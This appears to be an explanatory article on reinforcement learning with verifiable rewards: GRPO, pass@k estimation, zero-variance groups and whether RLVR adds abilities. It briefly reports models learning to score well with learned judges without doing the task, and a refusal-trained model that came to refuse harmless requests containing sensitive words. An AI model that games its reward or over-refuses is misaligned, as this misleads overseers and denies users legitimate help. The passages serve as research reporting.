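# What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot teach about tasks outside the model's reach

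## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what puts a task outside a model's reach?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The method suits mathematics problems with a known numerical answer and programming tasks that come with tests.

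In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, and a second neural network, fitted to people's preferences, scores them. RLVR has the same general set-up as this older method, but a program scores the responses instead of a neural network.

Researchers developed the method over about a year. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most RLVR work now uses, but still scored answers with a learned reward model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave RLVR its name and used a program to score answers, with an older algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek combined GRPO with program-checked rewards on a large scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its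 model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Developers have since applied the method well beyond competition problems. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars) lists code, formal proofs, tool use and agent environments, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training runs on search agents and on repairing real software.

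### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a school arithmetic problem. A theatre has 37 rows of 48 seats, and 159 seats are empty; how many people are sitting down? The dataset includes the answer, 1,617, which is available to the checking program but not to the model.

Each training step starts by sampling a group of rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt at the prompt. At every token, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and a random draw picks one, so repeated attempts can differ. Researchers call the model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 rollouts per prompt, with 32 prompts in each step, and Shao and colleagues used 64 per prompt. For this example, suppose the model produces eight rollouts. Two give the answer 1,617, three add the empty seats instead of subtracting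 them and give 1,935, and the other three make multiplication errors.

A program called the verifier then marks each rollout right (1) or wrong (0). Here it extracts the final number and compares it with 1,617, ignoring the working. For a programming task, it would run the submitted code against tests. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for its reasoning problems because, in its experience, a model learns during long training to score well with such a judge without doing the task well.

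The rewards are now two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout scored than its group. It subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.433:

- each correct rollout: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong rollout: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do for any group. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, each advantage would have been zero. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used, instead compares rewards with the predictions of a separate network. That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves a good deal of memory by using the group average.

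Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable. The advantage sets the direction and size of the change. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a correct rollout includes a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour too. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further once it has moved a set distance from its old value. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave it out. The next step starts from the updated policy with new prompts. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps.

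The model never sees a worked solution during this process. The number 1,617 affects training only through the 1s and 0s, so the algorithm can reward only what the model itself has written. An update also affects other responses, including those to other problems, because they all depend on the same parameters, but it has to start from a rollout that scored better than others sampled with it.

The base model is the model before the RLVR run under discussion, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. Lambert and colleagues began RLVR only after supervised fine-tuning and a round of preference training. In the main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the base model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger system. A finding about what RLVR adds to the base model therefore depends on how much earlier training that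 model has had.

### Counting successes: pass@k

Let p be the success rate on one problem, the probability that a single rollout is correct. The chance that k independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p directly. An evaluator samples n rollouts, counts the c correct ones, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The tempting shortcut is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that this is biased (it comes out too low on average) and gave an estimator that is right on average:

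1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k rollouts that contain no success. For the theatre problem, n = 8 and c = 2. With k = 4 there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four rollouts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68.

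A benchmark score at pass@k is the average of such estimates over many problems, and the formula does not work on averages. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on their 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had a success rate of 0.288, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. But success rates vary widely between problems, and three examples printed in the paper had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

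Success also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks tokens other than its most probable ones. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More variety makes each attempt less accurate but raises the chance that at least one of many succeeds.

### Two meanings of "outside reach"

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k at large k to measure what a model can potentially solve. Much of the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable depends on such measurements. But saying that a problem is outside a model's reach can mean either that correct responses have practically no probability under the policy, or only that no correct response turned up in the attempts made.

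The formula shows how far apart these are. The table gives the chance of at least one success for four success rates.

| Success rate p | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

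If a model has a probability of p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem will probably look impossible after eight attempts, but the model will almost always solve it at least once in 5,000. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran their base model on a set of puzzles called "dice". It solved none of them with four attempts per question, 2% with eight, 20% with 64, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192.

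The last layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has one too. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. This barely weakens their argument, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that random tokens match a particular 200-token solution is one in 10^1000 per attempt. (Common sampling settings also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some texts impossible.) In practice, p has to be large enough to matter for the number of attempts that anyone will make. "Within reach" will therefore mean solved at least once in a stated number of attempts.

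Training tends to use far fewer attempts per problem than testing does. DeepSeek's run went through its problems about 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each time, or roughly 26 attempts per problem. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.001 would have had a 2.6% chance of producing at least one correct rollout in the whole run. An evaluator with 8,192 attempts would almost certainly find the same problem solvable. Training on other problems may, however, raise the success rate during the run.

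A run of failures sets an upper limit on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, but no lower limit. Wu and colleagues give the standard calculation: after n failures and no success, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After eight failures the limit is 0.31, so the model might still solve the problem nearly one time in three. After 8,192 failures it is about 0.00037. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled many models up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming tasks with one attempt per task and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the tasks in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data held less code. The experiment cannot distinguish whether Pythia's true success rate on any one of those tasks is one in 100,000 or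 one in 10^50. At the first rate, finding a solution would only take more time or money for sampling.

A more direct test is to take a correct solution from another source and compute the probability the model assigns to it. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions to AIME problems written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. It was 1.70 on problems that the base model had solved and its RLVR-trained version had not, and 8.76 on problems that neither had solved. This suggests that correct solutions really are less probable on the problems neither model solved. However, the two figures come from only a handful of problems, and a model that assigns low probability to one solution may still be able to reach the answer another way.

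A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a success rate of 0.001, the third row of the table, and would get nearly every problem right at least once in 5,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning, as did five of six AIME problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain most of the rare successes in this check, but it covered few problems, and lucky guesses are a greater risk at several thousand attempts.

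### Failing to solve and failing to check

All of this assumes that a correct response is recognised when it appears. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on competition mathematics. Its coverage, measured with the answer key, was 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. When the researchers chose a final answer without the key, by majority vote or with a learned reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. Even with 10,000 attempts, these methods chose a wrong answer for more than half the problems, although the model had produced a right answer to nearly all of them.

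A faulty check can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite some of the base model's responses before scoring them because the verifier accepted numbers in only one notation and the model had written correct values in another. Brown and colleagues found that a larger Llama model could not reach 100% coverage on a set of grade-school problems because the answer key was wrong for one of them.

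In the opposite case, a program can check every answer reliably, but the model never finds a correct one. Lean, a language for formal mathematics, lets a computer confirm every step of a proof. A weak model can still fail to prove the same theorem 10,000 times, which leaves RLVR with no correct attempt to reward. When the task is advising on a company merger or reading a damaged manuscript, a model might well be right in half its attempts, but RLVR still could not use them because no program can tell which ones are right.

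## Why does a problem that is always failed or always solved teach nothing?

GRPO learns from a problem only when some rollouts in the group succeed and others fail, as the formula for the advantage shows. For rollout i, with reward r_i, it is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Take a group of eight with one correct rollout. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, which gives:

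- the correct rollout: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65
- each of the seven wrong rollouts: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38

A lone success gets a larger advantage than the +1.73 that each of the two successes gets in the theatre example, so GRPO makes good use of rare successes.

If none of the eight rollouts in a group is correct, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the top of the fraction 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are 0. The same happens when all eight rollouts are correct, because every reward is 1 and so is the mean. A rollout with an advantage of 0 has no effect on the update.

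Researchers call this a zero-variance group. It takes as much compute to generate as any other group, and *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating rollouts took about half the time of each training step.

### The chance that a group carries signal

If a problem has success rate p, all G rollouts are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group contains both outcomes is what remains:

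1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time gives a signal as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time. When p is small, p^G is negligible and the formula nearly equals pass@G.

Groups of 64 rollouts provide a learning signal on many problems with success rates between 0.01 and 0.1. They help much less at 0.001, where eight times as many rollouts give about eight times the chance of a group with both successes and failures. At that level, larger groups need as many rollouts to find a success as repeated small ones.

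Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated that more than half of all groups carry no signal when the success rate is below 0.083 for groups of eight rollouts, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use the same calculation to decide which problems get full weight in training. For at most one group in ten to lack signal, the success rate must be between about 0.25 and 0.75 with eight rollouts, or between 0.035 and 0.965 with 64.

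### Why the limit is wider than GRPO

Comparing rollouts within a group makes the limit easy to see, but other algorithms face it too. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to the model's parameters is called the score vector of y, and it points in the direction that makes y more probable. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses. Three steps give its gradient, ∇p:

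1. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the score vector of y. Adding this up over the correct responses gives ∇p = p·s₊, where s₊ is the average score vector of correct responses.
2. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. With s₋ as the average score vector of wrong responses, this means p·s₊ + (1 − p)·s₋ = 0.
3. Solving step 2 for s₋ gives s₊ − s₋ = s₊ / (1 − p). Putting this into step 1 gives the result:

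∇p = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋).

With a reward of 0 or 1, p is also the average reward, so this is the gradient that any policy-gradient method estimates. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. In principle, the difference between the score vectors could grow enough to offset a small factor. But Aphale and Liu prove that if the length of the score vectors is bounded, the gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

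The limit would therefore remain even with unlimited rollouts. They would measure the gradient exactly, but the gradient itself is tiny on a problem that the model almost never solves.

### What other parts of the algorithm change

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to lopsided groups. If a share u of the group is correct, the update without the division is u(1 − u) times the difference between the average score vectors of the correct and wrong rollouts. With the division, the factor is the square root of u(1 − u). A group with one success in eight then gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, instead of 44%. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Train Less, Learn More* for the squared size of the update, assuming rollouts of equal length and no KL penalty. Both factors are zero when u is 0 or 1. Some variants of GRPO omit the division, but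 Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Groups Split* that this creates no advantage where the rewards are identical.

PPO uses a learned value network in place of the group average, so the update can be nonzero even when every rollout fails. If the network predicts 0.1 for a problem and all eight rollouts fail, each has an advantage of about −0.1. Other methods have a similar effect. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) mentions REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages globally instead of within each group. Zhang and colleagues estimate the success rate as if the model had made two extra attempts, one right and one wrong, so eight failures give an estimate of 1/10 instead of 0.

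In all these cases the eight failures get the same push downwards. If the problem's success rate p is zero, these pushes cancel out over many groups, because by step 2 the score vectors of all responses average to zero. A single update moves probability from the sampled wrong responses to other wrong responses. Luo and colleagues describe the same effect at the level of tokens, where the probability taken from a sampled token goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, regardless of which is right. If p is small but above zero, pushing down wrong responses slightly favours the correct ones, by an amount that again shrinks with p.

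PPO's network also scores partial responses, which might help more. If it has learned from other problems that a certain kind of step often leads to success, it can favour that step even in a rollout that fails. Aphale and Liu write that both PPO and RLOO, another common algorithm, partly hide the loss of signal. This seems mistaken for RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and so also gets no signal when all rewards are equal.

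The KL penalty for drifting from the reference copy still acts in a zero-variance group. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EP-GRPO* that it is then the only thing guiding a standard GRPO update. But the reference copy normally contains nothing about the answer that the model did not start with. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. This may produce a rare correct response more often, but it encourages wrong alternatives just as much.

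Aphale and Liu tried remedies of both kinds on a small coding model that had become much worse during RLVR. Adding a KL penalty lowered its best pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. They also used label smoothing in fine-tuning to spread out the model's probabilities before RLVR, and the best pass@10 during RLVR was only 0.214. Each test used one setting and one random seed. The second result is also strange, because the smoothed model began with a pass@1 of 0.600, and pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 on the same problems. Either the model lost most of its ability before the first measurement or the two scores are not comparable.

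### How other problems can help

A problem that gives no training signal can still become solvable through training on other problems, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one algebra problem may improve the model's arithmetic elsewhere, or teach it to put the final answer where the verifier checks for it. Either change could raise the success rate on a problem the model has so far always failed, and that problem can then provide a signal too.

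Ellison and colleagues built a method on this effect. They trained small Qwen3 models on 512 problems from a pool of 17,398, then ran the original and trained versions four times on each problem in the pool. About 97% of the problems were not used in training, yet the success rate on some of them rose from near zero. In the main run, the researchers sampled more often the problems that had risen from near zero without becoming too easy. For the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of mathematics groups with a training signal rose from 45.8% to 60.7%, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%.

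The changes on untrained problems were therefore reliable enough to be useful. But four failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach to begin with, since a problem with a success rate of 0.5 has a 6% chance of four failures in a row. The help from other problems was also limited, since the chance of an all-wrong group hardly fell during the main run for the quarter of problems that this method ranked lowest.

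A larger run by Le and colleagues had to rely almost entirely on such transfer at first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard competition problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. At the start, about 99% of the groups in each batch of 512 problems had zero variance, which left only a handful to learn from. That share fell as training went on, so updates from a few problems must have made many others solvable. Some of this early progress may have been in formatting answers correctly rather than in mathematics.

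### How common zero-variance groups are

Measured rates are high. Model sizes in the table are in billions of parameters (B).

| Study | Training run | Groups without signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B and 7B | over 35%, counting only all-wrong groups |
| Yu and colleagues | school competition mathematics, G = 8 | 58.8% of 16,882 recorded steps |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3 models, 1.7B and 4B, mathematics and logic, G = 8 | 47% to 63% |
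| Le and colleagues | Qwen3 models, 1.7B and 8B, mathematics | about 30% to 99%, depending on the stage |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5 coding model, 3B, at its worst point, G = 8 | 85%, calculated |

These rates depend heavily on how well the problems suit the model. When Le and colleagues gave the same 8B model an easier set of problems, the starting share of zero-variance groups was about 30%, down from 99%. The share can also rise or fall during training. It rose from 53.6% early in Yu and colleagues' run to 61.8% late in the run, and it rose in Le and colleagues' 1.7B run as the model came to solve more problems every time. *EchoRL* also reports a growing share of problems on which every rollout succeeds. Some training systems respond by replacing zero-variance groups with groups from other problems, which is called dynamic sampling.

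Aphale and Liu calculated the 85% share of zero-variance groups, rather than counting them, by putting an average success rate of 0.020, measured on 40 test problems, into the formula for eight rollouts. Success rates differ between problems, and for a given average this can only increase the share, so 85% would be a minimum if the training problems had the same average. They also argue that the missing signal locked the model into a self-reinforcing collapse. The timing only partly fits this. The model's success rate had already dropped from 0.187 to 0.085 by step 50, and according to the formula, 81% and 51% of groups would still provide signal at those rates. Its pass@10 later recovered from 0.176 to 0.331. Missing signal may have slowed the recovery, but something else must have started the decline.

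Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that the version with more groups in which every answer was wrong tended to score worse on tests (a correlation of −0.86). This is weak evidence that zero-variance groups hold a model back, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

When a model always succeeds, the signal disappears, even if the model earns the reward in a poor way. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this in a model trained to refuse harmful requests. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and the updates became much weaker. By then the model had learned to refuse harmless requests that contained sensitive words, and the reward gave little further pressure to correct this.

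### Can token entropy replace the missing signal?

Le and colleagues argue that zero-variance groups are still useful. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats groups with mixed results exactly as GRPO does. In a zero-variance group it gives each token t an advantage based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at that point. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when many tokens are plausible. With H_t for the entropy at token t and H_max for the highest entropy in the same response, the advantages are:

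- if all rollouts are correct: +α·H_t
- if all rollouts are wrong: −α·(H_max − H_t)

The constant α is 0.1 in the main experiments. If the highest token entropy in a failed response is 3, a token with entropy 2 gets −0.10 and a token with entropy 0.2 gets −0.28. The reasoning is that uncertain tokens often mark points where a solution could go either way, so a milder penalty leaves the model free to try those points again.

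The only information about correctness here is the plus or minus sign, which comes from the verifier and is the same for the whole group. Entropy sets the size. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, object that a model can be equally uncertain when it is exploring a good alternative and when it is confused. Under RL-ZVP, a confident and correct step in a failed solution gets a large penalty, while a hesitant mistake gets a small one. Correct steps in failed solutions are common. When Yu and colleagues had another language model check the individual steps in wrong answers to mathematics problems, it judged 51.5% of them correct. (GRPO penalises such steps too, but only when another rollout in the group has succeeded.)

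The score-vector argument leads to the same conclusion for a problem with a success rate of exactly zero. H_t depends only on the text before token t, so it is the same whichever token the model picks next, and its contribution to the update averages to zero over the possible picks. H_max, however, depends on the whole response. It penalises failed responses more when their peak uncertainty is high, which favours responses with lower peaks whether or not they are closer to being correct. LENS, a related method tested in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), penalises a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it, but that confidence does not indicate what the right answer is either.

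RL-ZVP did improve results in the experiments of Le and colleagues. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 33.9% against 31.1% for GRPO with the 1.7B model, and 55.1% against 49.9% with the 8B model. Their tests of the separate parts, run on the 1.7B model with three of the benchmarks, make the cause harder to identify:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, α = 0.1 | 49.9% |
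| using all-wrong but not all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| using all-correct but not all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| +1 or −1 for every token, without entropy | 46.9% |
| α = 0.05 | 46.8% |
| α = 0.001 | 47.8% |

The version that used the verifier's verdict without entropy gained almost nothing over GRPO. That fits the argument above, although this version also used much larger advantages than the full method, which may have hurt its results. Including all-wrong groups but not all-correct ones added half a point. Halving α removed the whole gain, but making it a hundred times smaller brought back a third, so differences of a point may be noise. Most of the full method's gain over GRPO in this table also comes from a single benchmark of 40 problems.

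Xu and colleagues tested RL-ZVP independently and got mixed results in average pass@16 on seven benchmarks, four in mathematics and three in other subjects. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL-ZVP scored 60.7%, below both GRPO (62.5%) and the untrained model (62.3%). With a 4B Qwen3 model, it scored 70.4%, above both GRPO (68.5%) and the untrained model (68.7%). The method changes what a model learns and sometimes helps, but there is no good evidence that it teaches a model to solve the problems it always fails.

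Xu and colleagues propose a signal that does contain information about the answer. They show the model a reference answer and measure how much this changes the probability of each token the model had already written. A token that becomes much less probable is likely to be a mistake. In a separate experiment that used only zero-advantage problems, their method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average. They also tested the signal by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B restart its solutions just after selected tokens. Accuracy was about 57% when the reference answer had left the token's probability unchanged, and about 48% when it had made the token ten times less probable. Restarting after tokens that had become more probable did not improve accuracy, so the signal was better at locating errors than at pointing to a correct solution.

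## Does this training only make existing abilities more reliable?

GRPO can reward only responses that the model itself writes, so the simplest account of RLVR is that it makes correct responses more frequent without adding new ones, which researchers call sharpening. For example, a model that solved a problem once in a hundred attempts before training might solve it in half its attempts afterward. Its benchmark scores rise even though it could already solve the problem. In extension, the trained model solves problems that the base model did not solve in the same large number of attempts. Sharpening and extension both raise the score for a single attempt, so researchers cannot use that score to distinguish them.

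### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in April 2025 by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. Most of their mathematics tests used models that another group had trained from Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The tests covered six benchmarks, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME, with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base and trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

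The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started far ahead of their base models but also lost the lead as attempts increased. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images gave similar results.

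Average accuracy can rise while coverage falls because training raises success rates on some problems and lowers them on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@128 drops from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in the 7B model's results on Minerva, where RLVR increased both the number of problems solved in nearly every attempt and the number never solved.

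They also compared which problems each version solved. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They list individual results for part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On that part, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

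Yue and colleagues also compared the solutions themselves. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model, then computed the base model's perplexity on them, which is lower for more probable text. Its perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own, so the trained model was writing the kind of solution that the base model was already likely to produce. Two problems are a very small sample, however, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so one improbable but decisive token may barely change it. In a 1,000-token solution, a token that the base model would pick only once in a million times raises the perplexity by about 1.4%.

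### Longer training and other algorithms

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They used 2,000 competition problems for training, 821 similar ones for testing, and eight rollouts per problem. The scores are percentages.

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
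| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of them solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about three points. After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the test problems, so most of the later gain was specific to problems the model had practised. Over the same steps, pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than four points. Some of the decline in pass@256 may therefore be ordinary overfitting, which more varied training problems might reduce. The run was also short compared with DeepSeek's 10,400 steps, and advocates of prolonged training argue that new abilities take longer to appear.

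The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, ReMax (which measures each rollout against the model's most probable response) and DAPO, a GRPO variant with dynamic sampling. On the test problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, so this comparison is better evidence that RLVR added no abilities than that it removed any. Every algorithm's single-attempt score was still at least 41 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts, so RLVR also left most of the possible improvement in reliability unrealized.

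They also tried three changes to the set-up. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap.

### What the theory proves

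Wu and colleagues describe what sharpening would look like in its ideal form. Let c be the base model's success rate on a problem. Suppose training finds the policy with the best balance between reward and closeness to the base model, as measured by KL divergence. That policy multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor w, leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new success rate is

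wc / (1 − c + wc).

With c = 0.001 and w = 1,000, the success rate becomes 0.5, so sharpening can turn a problem that looks hopeless in ordinary use into one the model solves half the time. The correct responses also keep their relative frequencies, and pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must then come from how real training differs from this ideal, such as by learning from a few samples and changing parameters that all problems share.

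Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem about a policy's support, the set of correct responses that it gives a probability above zero. According to the theorem, RLVR can never add a response to the base model's support, because a response with zero probability never appears in a rollout and so never earns a reward. It would follow that the trained model could not solve more problems than the base model if both had unlimited attempts.

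This argument rules out nothing for an actual language model, which gives every finite text a probability above zero, so pass@k approaches 100% both before and after training as k grows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros are rare in practice. The argument is also incomplete because the model uses the same parameters for all responses, so updates on other responses can make an unsampled one more probable.

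They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000, below which a response would hardly ever turn up in training. A second theorem limits the probability that a single update can give to a response below the threshold. Without deliberate exploration, the limit is

w(τ + √(2δ)),

where τ is the threshold, w is again the extra weight on correct responses, and δ is the largest KL divergence from the base model that the policy has been allowed. Take w = 2, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, which is a very small divergence for a whole response. The limit comes to 0.28, so the theorem would let a response go from one in 10,000 to more than one in four. It restricts the policy only when the policy has barely moved, and many RLVR runs have no KL penalty to keep it there. The practical claim that RLVR stays within the base model's reach has to rest on experiments with finite numbers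 of attempts.

### Gains and losses at thousands of attempts

Wu and colleagues ran such experiments with far more attempts than most. They compared each trained model with its base model, counting the benchmark problems that only the trained model solved at least once and those that only the base model did.

| Trained model | Attempts per problem (mathematics / other) | Solved by both | Newly solved | No longer solved |
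|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Chance contributes to both columns, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192. But if training had changed nothing, chance should produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance for ProRL is far too large to be explained by chance, but the one for Phi-4 could easily be.

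ProRL's trained model solved 36 (about 4%) of the 841 problems its base model had missed. Some of these may be real extensions of the model's abilities, so the counts do not support the strongest form of the sharpening view, that a trained model solves nothing new.

### Where the variety goes

RLVR also makes a model's answers less varied. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DAPO-32B averaged 61.3% accuracy, up from 43.0% for its base model, and the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Part of that drop in entropy is unavoidable, because a model that is right more often gives the same right answer more often. But a model can also lose whole ways of solving a problem, because it no longer tries them or can no longer finish them.

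Zhou and Li (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. For example, two ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 are 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, so these two share the opening "4 ×". They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles.

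| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

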